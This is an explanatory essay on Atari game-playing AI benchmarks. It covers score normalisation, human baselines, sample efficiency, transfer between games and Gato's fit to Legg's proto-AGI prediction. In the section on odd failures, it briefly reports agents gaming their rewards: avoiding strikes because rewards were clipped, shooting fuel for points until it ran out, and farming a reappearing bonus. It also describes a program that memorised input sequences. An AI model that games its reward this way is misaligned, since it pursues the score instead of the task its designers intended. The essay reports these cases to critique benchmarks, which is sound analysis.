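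It is also unclear how much visual learning the games require. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the deep network with simple linear formulas that used fixed visual features, which they designed around assumptions built into DQN's network. Machado and colleagues report that a program of this kind performed comparably to DQN in several games. Learning to interpret the screen was an achievement, but Atari screens are flat and simple, and a programmer can supply much of what the network has to learn.

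### The human-normalised score

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, since 20 points is nearly perfect in Pong and almost nothing in Seaquest. Researchers therefore convert them to a human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play gets 0% and the human baseline gets 100%. A negative result means that the agent did worse than random play.

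Agent57, a DeepMind agent that Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, introduced, scored about 297,638 in the maze game Alien. Random play scores 227.8 and the human baseline is 7,127.7:

$$\frac{297{,}638 - 227.8}{7{,}127.7 - 227.8} = \frac{297{,}410.2}{6{,}899.9} \approx 4{,}310\%$$

In Bowling it scored about 251, with 23.1 for random play and 160.7 for the human baseline:

$$\frac{251 - 23.1}{160.7 - 23.1} = \frac{227.9}{137.6} \approx 166\%$$

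The maximum possible score differs between games, so Agent57's percentage score being 26 times as high in Alien as in Bowling doesn't mean it is 26 times as good at Alien. A perfect game of Bowling is worth 300 points, or about 201%, and Agent57 had covered 82% of the distance from random play to perfection. In Skiing, perfect play gets only 108% because the human baseline is so close to the best possible time. In other games, an agent that never dies can keep adding points for as long as the experimenter lets it play.

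These differences distort any average. The seven games from 2013 already show the problem:

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
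| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN's median score is 53%, and its worst is 6%. The mean is 143%, but Breakout alone contributes 80 of those points, so the mean alone gives the false impression that DQN played these games much better than a person.

Seven years later the summaries still pointed in different directions. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns to predict how a game will develop and uses the predictions to plan ahead. Badia and colleagues compared it with Agent57:

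| Measure over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |
| Mean after capping each game at 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |

MuZero is ahead on the mean and the median, although it learned almost nothing in several games. Its score of 27,469% in Beam Rider adds 482 points to its mean. Raising its scores to the human baseline in the six games where it fell short would add only about 10 points. The capped mean shows these failures more clearly because it counts scores above 100% as 100%. MuZero averaged only about 4% on those six games, as calculated from its capped mean.

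A system's lowest scores are the most informative for testing generality. A person who plays most of these games passably can usually make some progress in the rest, so a machine that scores thousands of per cent in one game and nothing in another is probably not playing the way people do.

### What Agent57 added

Agent57 developed out of Never Give Up, an earlier DeepMind agent that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. This gives it something to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge long before the first points. The agent keeps a memory of the current playthrough and gets a larger bonus when a screen differs from those it has already stored. The bonus can be up to five times larger for screens that are also unusual compared with everything in its training so far. The agent then learns from a combined reward:

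$$r = r^{e} + \beta\, r^{i}$$

Here $r^{e}$ is the reward from the game, $r^{i}$ is the bonus, and $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus. An agent with $\beta = 0$ is trained only on the game reward.

Badia and colleagues use a toy game to show how the two rewards can conflict. The agent walks around a room of 15 × 15 squares, empty except for one coin, and touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. The agent should go straight to the coin to get points, but it would collect the most novelty by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. When one network learned both behaviours, the agent got worse at fetching the coin as the novelty bonus increased. Agent57 therefore uses separate networks for the two rewards.

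It also learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, which range from exploring heavily to pursuing only points. Each has its own $\beta$ and discount factor. At the start of each playthrough, a controller chooses a policy, favouring those that have recently led to high scores in the game while still trying others. In several games it shifted from exploratory policies early in training toward point-seeking ones later.

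Skiing shows why the discount factor matters. The player goes downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the reward arrives only at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mistake at the top of the hill has almost no effect on what the agent learns. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the highest value available to Agent57, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps 90% of its weight. Using a value that high in every game made an older agent unstable, so Badia and colleagues used the controller to select the value.

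Agent57's network also retains information from earlier in a game, beyond the last few frames. Badia and colleagues trained it on stretches of play twice as long as they had used before, which helped most in the space game Solaris.

The claim that Agent57 is above the human benchmark on all 57 games means that, in each game, the highest average score it reached at any point in training was above the average score of the human baseline. Badia and colleagues trained the agent from scratch six times on each game and averaged its scores over the six runs and over 50 playthroughs at a time.

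Agent57 needed 5 billion frames per game, about two and a half years of continuous play at normal speed, to pass the baseline in the first 51 games. Skiing, the last game, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Badia and colleagues name data efficiency as a direction for further work, and other researchers have since asked what an agent can learn from two hours of play.

### Who the human players were

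In the 2015 experiment, the human baseline for each of the original 49 games was a professional games tester's average score. According to the paper, which Grace quotes, the tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, without sound and without being able to pause or save. Grace notes that it is less clear where the human scores for the other eight games came from.

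Two hours is enough for a person to learn the controls of a simple game, but not to become an expert, so the baseline reasonably represents a competent adult who has recently started. Testing more people would have made it more reliable, because one tester can be unusually good or bad at a particular game. DQN had up to 200 million frames to reach its scores, which Machado and colleagues put at about 38 days of play.

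The baseline is far too low to support claims of superhuman play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records for 58 games in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* On the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median record is 4,400%. Agent57's median is less than half that, although the two sets of games differ slightly.

Toromanoff and colleagues then made a new scale on which the world record is 100%. They tested an improved relative of DQN called Rainbow-IQN. Its median score was 3.1%, and it beat the record in only four games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also recommends using world records and concludes that the agents of the time were still far from superhuman.

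However, a world record is a poor standard for human-level play, because almost everyone would fail to meet it. It is also the best result of one devoted player, often after several hours in a single session, while an agent's score is an average over many attempts. By 2020, the evidence supported the claim that agents could beat a fairly inexperienced adult at these games, but not that they could beat the best players.

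Time limits can also distort the comparison. Toromanoff and colleagues note that many later experiments let agents play for up to 30 minutes, whereas the tester had five. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, an agent that scores points as fast as the tester could reach roughly 600% because it can play six times as long.

Some of the agents' failures look odd to a person. Rainbow-IQN learned to avoid strikes in Bowling because its program had clipped all rewards to the same size. Knocking down pins a few at a time gave it many small rewards, while a perfect game would have counted as just one. Toromanoff and colleagues suggested a method that preserves differences in reward size, and Agent57 uses one of this kind. In River Raid, Rainbow-IQN shot the fuel containers for immediate points and then ran out of fuel. A human player would recognise fuel as something to collect.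 In Bank Heist, it collected the same reappearing bonus over and over until time ran out.

### Changes to the protocol

The original environment had no randomness, so the same sequence of inputs always produced the same game. An agent could therefore do well by memorising one good sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a variation. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

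Their remedy was "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous input instead of using the new one. With this change, the Brute's average score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308. DQN's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, which is good evidence that DQN was responding to the screen and had not merely memorised a sequence.

Machado and colleagues recommended several other changes:

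- Researchers should choose an agent's settings on a few training games and then test it on others. Many had adjusted their settings on the same games they reported.
- The agent should learn only from the end of the game. Some experiments also told it when it had lost a life, which gives away part of the rules.
- Researchers should report the average of the last 100 playthroughs at fixed points in training. The common alternative was to report the best version of the agent, which hides unstable learning and tends to select lucky results.

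Toromanoff and colleagues also wanted every agent to choose from all 18 inputs, even in games where only a few have any effect. When they retested Rainbow, the agent from which they developed Rainbow-IQN, under stricter rules, its median on the world-record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. This drop is nearly as large as the whole improvement from DQN to Rainbow under matching conditions, so a change in the rules could easily look like several years of progress. Agent57 was scored by its highest average during training, which goes against the recommendation on reporting, though averaging over six runs should reduce the effect of lucky results.

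### A separate network for each game

Badia and colleagues used one learning method for all 57 games but trained a new network for each, so "one agent that plays 57 games" does not mean a single system that has learned them all. DQN also used one method and a new network for each game. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a DQN network that had learned one game could not play another well.

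DQN and Agent57 meet much of Legg's milestone because they learn dozens of games from the screen, but they start from scratch on each one and transfer nothing from one game to another. Later researchers have trained one network on many games. Whether that training helps the network learn a new game is a separate question.

The design also left out language, sound and any need to remember one game while playing another. The emulator supplied the score as a reward, so the agent did not have to infer what counted as success.

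The Atari results are now mostly of historical interest. Teachers still use them because the games are familiar and the learning cycle is simple enough to explain in a lecture. Slides from a university course in autumn 2025, *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover the paper of the same name. Agent57 passed the old human baseline on these games in 2020, so researchers would learn little from a new agent doing the same, though they could still learn something from how much play it needed.

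## Learning within a human's playing time

A final score does not show how much practice it took. If Agent57 needed 41 years of play to match a person's Skiing score and the person needed two hours, both would get a human-normalised score of 100%. The amount of practice matters for judging progress toward human-level AI because few tasks outside games allow decades of safe practice.

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which gives a simple conversion:

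$$\text{hours of play} = \frac{\text{frames}}{60 \times 3{,}600}$$

The professional tester practiced for two hours, or 432,000 frames. DQN trained for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours, which is 463 times as long as the tester. Agent57 practiced Skiing for about 361,000 hours, 180,000 times as long as the tester.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs. Researchers measure it either by limiting the amount of play and comparing scores, or by setting a target score and counting the frames an agent needs to reach it.

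### The Atari 100k test

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that limits how long an agent can play. The test, now known as Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes, per game. The agent starts each game with an untrained network, and researchers report its human-normalised score.

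The choice of games makes the test easier than it sounds. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games in which either their own agent or Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did better than random play within 100,000 decisions. Montezuma's Revenge is not among them. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues add in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) that allowing so few decisions encourages researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore.

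Papers usually report the mean and median score over the 26 games. Many also give the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. This keeps a very high score in one game from dominating the result, but it can also hide a game in which the agent learned nothing.

### Practising in a learned model

Kaiser and colleagues suggested that people learn games quickly partly because they can predict what their actions will do. Their agent, SimPLe, therefore learns to predict the game and then practises inside its own predictions:

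1. The agent plays the real game at random for 6,400 decisions.
2. A network trains on the recording. It learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the chosen action.
3. The agent practises in this simulated game. Each stretch starts from a real recorded frame and usually lasts only 50 decisions, because small errors in the predictions build up.
4. The agent plays the real game for another 6,400 decisions, adds them to the recording and returns to step 2. It goes around this loop 15 times.

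SimPLe made about 100,000 decisions in the real game and about 15.2 million in simulation. At four frames per decision, that is about two hours of real play and roughly 280 hours of simulated play. Its mean score was 44% and its median was 14%.

It was unclear whether the simulated practice explained the results. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that Rainbow, which has no model of the game, could do about as well after researchers adjusted its settings for short training. Each method was better on 13 of the 26 games.

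Two years later, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) made a stronger case for learned models in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Their agent, EfficientZero, builds on MuZero. It converts each screen into a compact list of numbers and predicts how that list will change, rather than predicting whole images.

Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero:

- They trained the model to make its predicted list match the one it computes from the real next screen. A reward is a single number and is often zero, while this comparison gives the network hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
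- They had the model predict the total reward over several steps. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
- They corrected for outdated experience. A recording from early in training shows what happened when the agent played badly, so EfficientZero uses fewer of the rewards that followed and estimates the rest by planning again with its current network.

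EfficientZero scored a mean of 194% and a median of 109%, and beat the tester in 14 games. DQN's median on the same games was 96% after about 500 times as much play. When Ye and colleagues removed the first change, EfficientZero's median fell to 34%. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting more information out of each frame.

The Dreamer agents also train inside a compact learned model. DreamerV3, from 2023, predicts 15 steps ahead. Its developers intended it for many kinds of task besides Atari.

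### Reusing the same experience

An agent can also learn more from two hours of play by training on its recordings more often. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, which would give it 25,000 updates in Atari 100k. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent called BBF that makes eight updates per decision, or 800,000 in total.

Reusing data this heavily can cause overfitting, in which the network fits its early experience so closely that it learns poorly from later experience. To counter this, every 40,000 updates BBF moves the weights of its image-processing layers halfway toward random values, resets the later layers completely and relearns from the stored recordings. These resets also helped it benefit from a much larger network than DQN's. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged only the network of an earlier agent, its performance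 fell sharply.

BBF is trained to predict its own future internal representations, much as EfficientZero is, but it does not plan with a model. It performed substantially worse without this prediction training.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF on 29 other Atari games to check whether they had designed it too closely around the 26. They used sticky actions, which prevent an agent from memorising a sequence. These games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN while playing about 500 times less.

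### The scores so far

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, reported the highest mean and median in this comparison:

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Games above the tester | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | 2 | 4% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% | 14 | 5% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 112% | 49% | 9 of 25 | 20% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | 12 | 54% |
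| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | 15 | 25% |

The DreamerV3 row is approximate. *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper about another learning method, lists different scores for DreamerV3, such as 20,300 instead of 12,250 in Battle Zone and 10 instead of 31 in Breakout.

These averages support the claim that an agent can match a fairly inexperienced adult on a typical game from this set after the same amount of play, but not that it can do so on every game. EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, where the tester scored about 30, and 100 points in Private Eye, where the tester scored almost 70,000. If each game's score is capped at 100%, BBF averages only about 66%.

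Progress on this test seems to have slowed. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates. With two updates per decision, the ensemble raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, while a single network of similar size reached only 72%. The ensemble's score is still below the 104.5% that BBF alone reached in 2023 with eight updates per decision. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to improve with more updates too, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

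### Reaching Agent57's standard with less play

Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind instead kept Agent57's target, the human baseline on all 57 games, and tried to reach it with less play. Their agent, MEME, did so within 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of play.

The 200-fold saving in the paper's title is based on each agent's slowest game. The saving was 721-fold on Skiing but only ninefold on Road Runner, and the median was 35-fold.

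MEME learns more from each stretch of play. Agent57 has 32 policies but trains only the one that produced the experience, whereas MEME trains all of them on it. MEME also calculates its learning targets with its current network. DQN and Agent57 use an older copy of the network for stability, which delays the spread of information about new rewards. To stay stable, MEME skips an update if its estimate has already moved far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away. Removing the combination of current-network targets and skipped updates hurt performance more than any other change Kapturowski and colleagues tested.

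After 200 million frames, the same amount of play as DQN, MEME was above the baseline in 54 of the 57 games. Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge were among the last games in which it passed the baseline. The full 75 days of play is about 900 times the tester's practice, so learning the hardest games still takes far more play than a human needs.

### Playing with a camera and a joystick

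Atari 100k counts only time in the game. The emulator pauses while the agent computes, whereas a person has to learn while the game keeps moving. BBF needs about ten hours of computing on half of a high-end graphics processor for its two hours of play.

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game Doom, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton helped build a version without this pause. In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), a camera points at a small screen and a robot moves a real Atari joystick. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after an image appears, excluding the time the network needs to choose an action. This delay is similar to a human reaction time. The agent still gets some help from coded markers beside the game, which signal when it has earned a reward.

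Javed and colleagues trained an agent on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours each. They repeated each experiment at least four times, and the agent improved in every game. They report average reward without a human comparison, so the results can't be placed on the usual scale relative to human performance.

The researchers then moved the trained agents to a second robot of the same design, and performance dropped in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved again in the two games where the agents were allowed to continue learning on the new robot. The size of the drop suggests that the agents had learned timings specific to the first robot, though a person would also have to adjust to a different joystick.

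### How quickly people learn

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) used the game Frostbite to show how differently people and DQN learn. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding animals and the water. DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score after more than 900 hours of play. BBF reached 54% after two hours, which is a large improvement.

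The Frostbite challenge also concerns whether a player can use what it has learned to pursue new goals. A person who has learned the game can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to finish each level at the last possible moment. An agent like BBF has learned to estimate future points, and those estimates are of little direct use when the goal changes. Atari 100k does not test this ability, so an agent could reach 100% in Frostbite without having it.

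People may not need the full two hours. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) tracked people's scores over time and found that they could play several games well within minutes. If so, a system could match a person's score after two hours and still learn more slowly. Comparing scores after five minutes, 15 minutes and an hour would show the difference in learning speed.

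*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent designed to learn at this speed. EMPA has built-in assumptions that a game contains objects, that some objects pursue goals, and that collisions between objects have effects. It learns each game's rules from experience, writes them as a small program and runs that program to plan. On 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as efficiently as people did.

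However, EMPA receives a description of the objects on the screen, so it does not meet Legg's condition about perceptual streams. Its designers also specified the general kind of rule it looks for. The result shows that an agent with suitable starting knowledge can learn these games in minutes, but not how a machine could acquire that knowledge itself.

### What people already know

An adult playing an unfamiliar game already has knowledge that an untrained network lacks, and game designers rely on that knowledge.

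In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game and made versions that hid different kinds of familiar information. Some disguised objects so that players couldn't tell what they were for, and others made objects hard to distinguish from the background. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 minutes when the researchers removed enough of these cues. General expectations, such as the idea that distinct objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike, were especially important.

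This tenfold slowdown supports the objection that comparing people with untrained networks is unfair. But 20 minutes is still much less than two hours, and the study used only one game. The players also kept whatever knowledge the new graphics did not disrupt, including how to explore an unfamiliar place, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast a person with no relevant knowledge would learn.

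Past experience also can't explain the whole gap between people and the early record holders. A 30-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 175,000 waking hours. Agent57 spent twice that long on Skiing alone. The agents in Atari 100k, however, have far less experience than a person, since they have only ever played two hours of one game.

The fair comparison depends on whether the test is meant to include prior knowledge. A comparison of learning methods should try to give both learners the same starting knowledge, which makes an adult a poor baseline. If the question is whether a machine can take on new tasks as a person does, the person should be allowed to use everything they know, and the machine should be allowed to use earlier experience too. Legg's milestone fits this second purpose because it requires transfer between games, which Atari 100k rules out.

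## Carrying skill over to new games

Atari 100k doesn't test transfer, the last part of Legg's milestone. A learner shows transfer by doing better on a new task, or learning it faster, because of what it learned earlier. To detect this, a tester needs to compare the learner with a second one of the same design that gets the same practice on the new game but has had no earlier training. Without that comparison, a high score on an unfamiliar game might only mean that the game is easy or that the learner learns every game quickly.

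### Measuring transfer

The two learners can differ in their starting scores, how fast they improve and their final scores. Suppose three copies of a program practise a new game in which red objects are deadly. The first copy has never played a game. The second has played a similar game, and the third has played a game in which red objects earned points.

| Practice on the new game | No earlier training | Similar game first | Misleading game first |
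|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 30 | 55 | 20 |
| 3 hours | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 hours | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Average | 30 | 47 | 22 |

The copy that played the similar game starts 20 points ahead of the untrained copy and reaches 60 points an hour sooner. Both finish at 60, so a tester who compared only final scores would find no transfer.

The copy that played the misleading game also starts ahead, perhaps because it has already learned to steer. But it needs three hours to reach 30 points, compared with two for the untrained copy, and it finishes 25 points behind. This is negative transfer, in which earlier training makes a learner worse at the new task.

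A single number can summarise the whole learning curve:

$$\text{transfer score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{average score with earlier training}}{\text{average score without it}}$$

The transfer score is 157% (47/30) for the similar game and 73% (22/30) for the misleading game. These scores depend on when the tester stops. After only one hour, the copy with the misleading experience would average 12.5 against the other copy's 5, a transfer score of 250%.

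The formula also leaves out the time spent on earlier training. Training a program for 100 hours to save one hour on the next game is worthwhile only if the same training also helps with hundreds of other games.

### Progressive networks

The simplest way to reuse a trained network is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on the new task. This tends to overwrite the old skill. At DeepMind, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tried to keep the old skill and still make use of it:

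1. A network learns the first game, and the researchers then freeze its weights.
2. They add a second network, or "column", with random weights for the second game.
3. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it, and also the output of the matching layer in the old column.
4. Training adjusts the new column and its connections to the old one, so the new column can use the old features, change them or ignore them.

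In symbols, layer $i$ of the second column computes

$$b_i = \max\left(0,\; W_i\, b_{i-1} + U_i\, a_{i-1}\right)$$

where $a$ stands for the outputs of the first column's layers and $b$ for those of the second. $W$ holds the new column's own weights, $U$ holds the weights on its connections from the old column, and the maximum replaces negative values with zero. A third column has one $U$ term for each of the two columns before it. If every $U$ were zero, the column would be an ordinary network learning from scratch.

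Rusu and colleagues first tested this on altered versions of Pong, with changed colours, added noise, or a flipped or shrunken picture. They then trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest and measured transfer to 12 other Atari games that they had picked at random. Each run lasted up to 160 million frames, or about 31 days of play, and they averaged the best three of 25 runs. Their transfer scores use the formula above:

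| Method | Pong variants: mean | Pong variants: median | Atari games: mean | Atari games: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the output layer only | 35% | 7% | 41% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 181% | 160% | 133% | 110% |
| Two columns, the first one random | 134% | 131% | 96% | 95% |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209% | 169% | 132% | 112% |
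| Progressive network, three columns | 222% | 183% | 140% | 111% |

The row with a random first column is a control. That column had learned nothing, yet adding it raised the mean on the Pong variants to 134%, so part of the gain there came from the larger network. Adding the column did not help on the 12 Atari games.

Transfer between different games was modest, with a median gain of 11% or 12%. Progressive networks showed positive transfer on eight of the 12 games and negative transfer on two, while fine-tuning the whole network gave positive transfer on only five. In the worst cases, the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features and learned none of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features may quickly lead an agent to a mediocre way of playing that it then fails to improve on, as in the example of the misleading game.

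The network also grows with every game, and someone has to specify which column to use. *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (2018) mentions a later method, "progress and compress", that limits the growth.

### New levels of a known game

A new level normally keeps the controls, the goal and most of the graphics of earlier levels, while a new game can change all of them. Legg's milestone concerns new games, but several well-known tests from the late 2010s used new levels, which are easier to produce in large numbers.

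*Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) introduced a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. OpenAI divided the levels into a training set and a test set, a split that the usual Atari tests lacked. An agent could practise on the training levels and then had a limited amount of play on each test level.

The benefit of earlier training depended heavily on the learning method. It roughly doubled PPO's average test score, from about 1,500 to 3,100, but raised Rainbow's by less than a tenth. People who had practised on the training levels averaged about 7,400. OpenAI then held a public contest on secret levels, and the winning entry scored about 4,700 out of a possible 10,000.

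The same company's *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates an unlimited supply of levels. Researchers can therefore vary the number of training levels and measure the effect on the generalisation gap, which is the average score on training levels minus the average score on new ones. The gap was still noticeable after agents had trained on 16,000 levels. A person who had finished even 100 levels of a platform game would probably find the next one no harder than the others.

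*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Procgen, in which OpenAI extended the idea of testing agents on unseen levels to 16 games. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on unseen levels as on the ones they had trained on.

The generalisation gap does not measure transfer. Suppose an agent scores 90 on its training levels and 60 on new ones, where an untrained agent would score 20. The gap is 30 points, but the earlier training still adds 40 points on the new levels. An agent that scores 20 on both sets of levels has no gap and has learned nothing useful.

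### Contests and generated worlds with unfamiliar games

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, tested programs on simple two-dimensional games that the entrants had not seen. Its main track supplied a simulator, so a program that searched through possible moves could play an unfamiliar game reasonably well without any earlier learning, and therefore without transferring skill from other games. A later track removed the simulator and let programs practise on some levels of a game before playing others, so it mainly tested how well they played new levels.

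DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, generated entire games. Its agents moved around three-dimensional landscapes and received a description of the goal, such as holding one object while keeping an opponent away from another. They trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes. DeepMind then tested them on games it had held out, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In one experiment, trained agents adapted to difficult new games after about 30 minutes of further training, whereas agents that started from scratch could not learn them. This properly measures transfer, but all the games used the same body, physics and set of objects, so they were more alike than Pong and Seaquest.

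In 2023 DeepMind followed this with an adaptive agent, AdA, for a version of XLand in which some of the rules were hidden. The agent got several attempts at each new task and improved between them by remembering what had happened, without any change to its weights. It adapted within minutes, about as fast as people do. It acquired this ability to learn quickly through very long training on related tasks.

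### How Gato turned 604 tasks into one kind of data

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, May 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that uses one set of weights to play Atari, caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. DQN and Agent57 had needed a new network for every game. Gato was trained on 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and eight collections of text or images.

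Gato works like a language model. It converts everything into tokens, the small units that such a model reads and predicts one at a time:

- A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces represents text, and each piece has a number.
- Images become squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which the network reads from left to right and top to bottom.
- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous values, such as the force at a robot's joint, go onto a scale from −1 to 1, which Gato divides into 1,024 steps. These get their own numbers, from 32,000 upwards.

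A game then becomes one long sequence in which the tokens for each screen come before the tokens for the action that followed. The network has about 1.2 billion weights and learns to predict the next token $s_l$ from the ones before it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m(l)\,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $m(l)$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learns to predict text and actions, but not the next screen.

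To play, Gato first receives part of a successful demonstration, which indicates the task. It then reads the current screen, predicts an action, sends it to the game and reads the next screen.

Gato learned by imitation. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded agents that each specialised in one environment, and mostly kept episodes with at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato reached more than half of the specialist's score on over 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size trained only on Atari did better, reaching that level in 44. Reed and colleagues think a larger network might close the gap, but they kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

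### The held-out tasks

Playing 604 tasks shows range. To test transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, trained a smaller version of Gato on the rest, and fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each missing task. They compared it with a network that started from scratch, a network with earlier training only on the same family of tasks, and a network that had seen only text and images:

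- In a task that requires swinging up a pole on a moving cart, training on everything worked best. Training on text and images alone gave no benefit.
- In a robot assembly task, training on everything was again best, by a smaller margin. Text and images alone led to negative transfer.
- In a three-dimensional apple-collecting game, earlier training on the same family of games was enough to get close to the maximum score. Text and images also helped, possibly because the game's pictures look fairly natural.
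- In the Atari game Boxing, no kind of earlier training helped. The network that started from scratch seemed to do better than all the others.

The Boxing result is the most relevant to Legg's milestone, because Gato had already trained on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. But Boxing was also one of the 12 target games for progressive networks, where columns trained earlier on Seaquest, River Raid and Pong helped, so the game itself does not seem to rule out transfer. The two experiments differ in many ways, including how the networks learned: progressive networks by playing and Gato from demonstrations.

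Gato did much better with a robot arm. Its training data showed the robot putting a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations, lasting less than three hours, of the robot putting the blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

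Gato could not learn a new task from a demonstration alone. Its memory holds 1,024 tokens, and one screen can take up more than 100, so only a few moments of a demonstration fit. In early trials, showing it a demonstration in an unfamiliar environment made no significant difference to its performance.

### Did Gato fulfil Legg's proto-AGI prediction?

Some readers have argued that Gato confirmed Legg's prediction of a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, or came surprisingly close. Gato does meet the requirement of a single system. In 2019, separate programs could do simple versions of most things on Legg's list, but nobody seems to have combined them. The rest of the prediction gives a mixed result:

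| What Legg predicted | What Gato did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Captioned photographs and played Atari from the screen | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | Had no sound among its inputs | No |
| Basic movement control | Stacked blocks with a real robot arm | Yes |
| Basic language | Held simple conversations, often with superficial or false replies | Yes |
| Abilities learnt, not preprogrammed | Learned all of them from recorded examples | Yes |
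| A range of simple problems, including new ones | Stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but needed more training for new tasks | Partly |
| By the end of 2019 | Appeared in May 2022 | No |

Taken literally, the prediction failed on sound and on the date. The missing sound is probably less serious. Researchers could likely have added simple sound processing, because Gato's method works with anything that can be turned into a sequence of tokens, and others had already built similar models of audio.

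Whether Gato met the condition on new problems is harder to judge. Without fine-tuning, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 24.5% of attempts with one set and 66.5% with another, about as well as a specialist program. This arguably meets the condition if a new shape counts as a new problem, but not if the machine is expected to work out an unfamiliar game.

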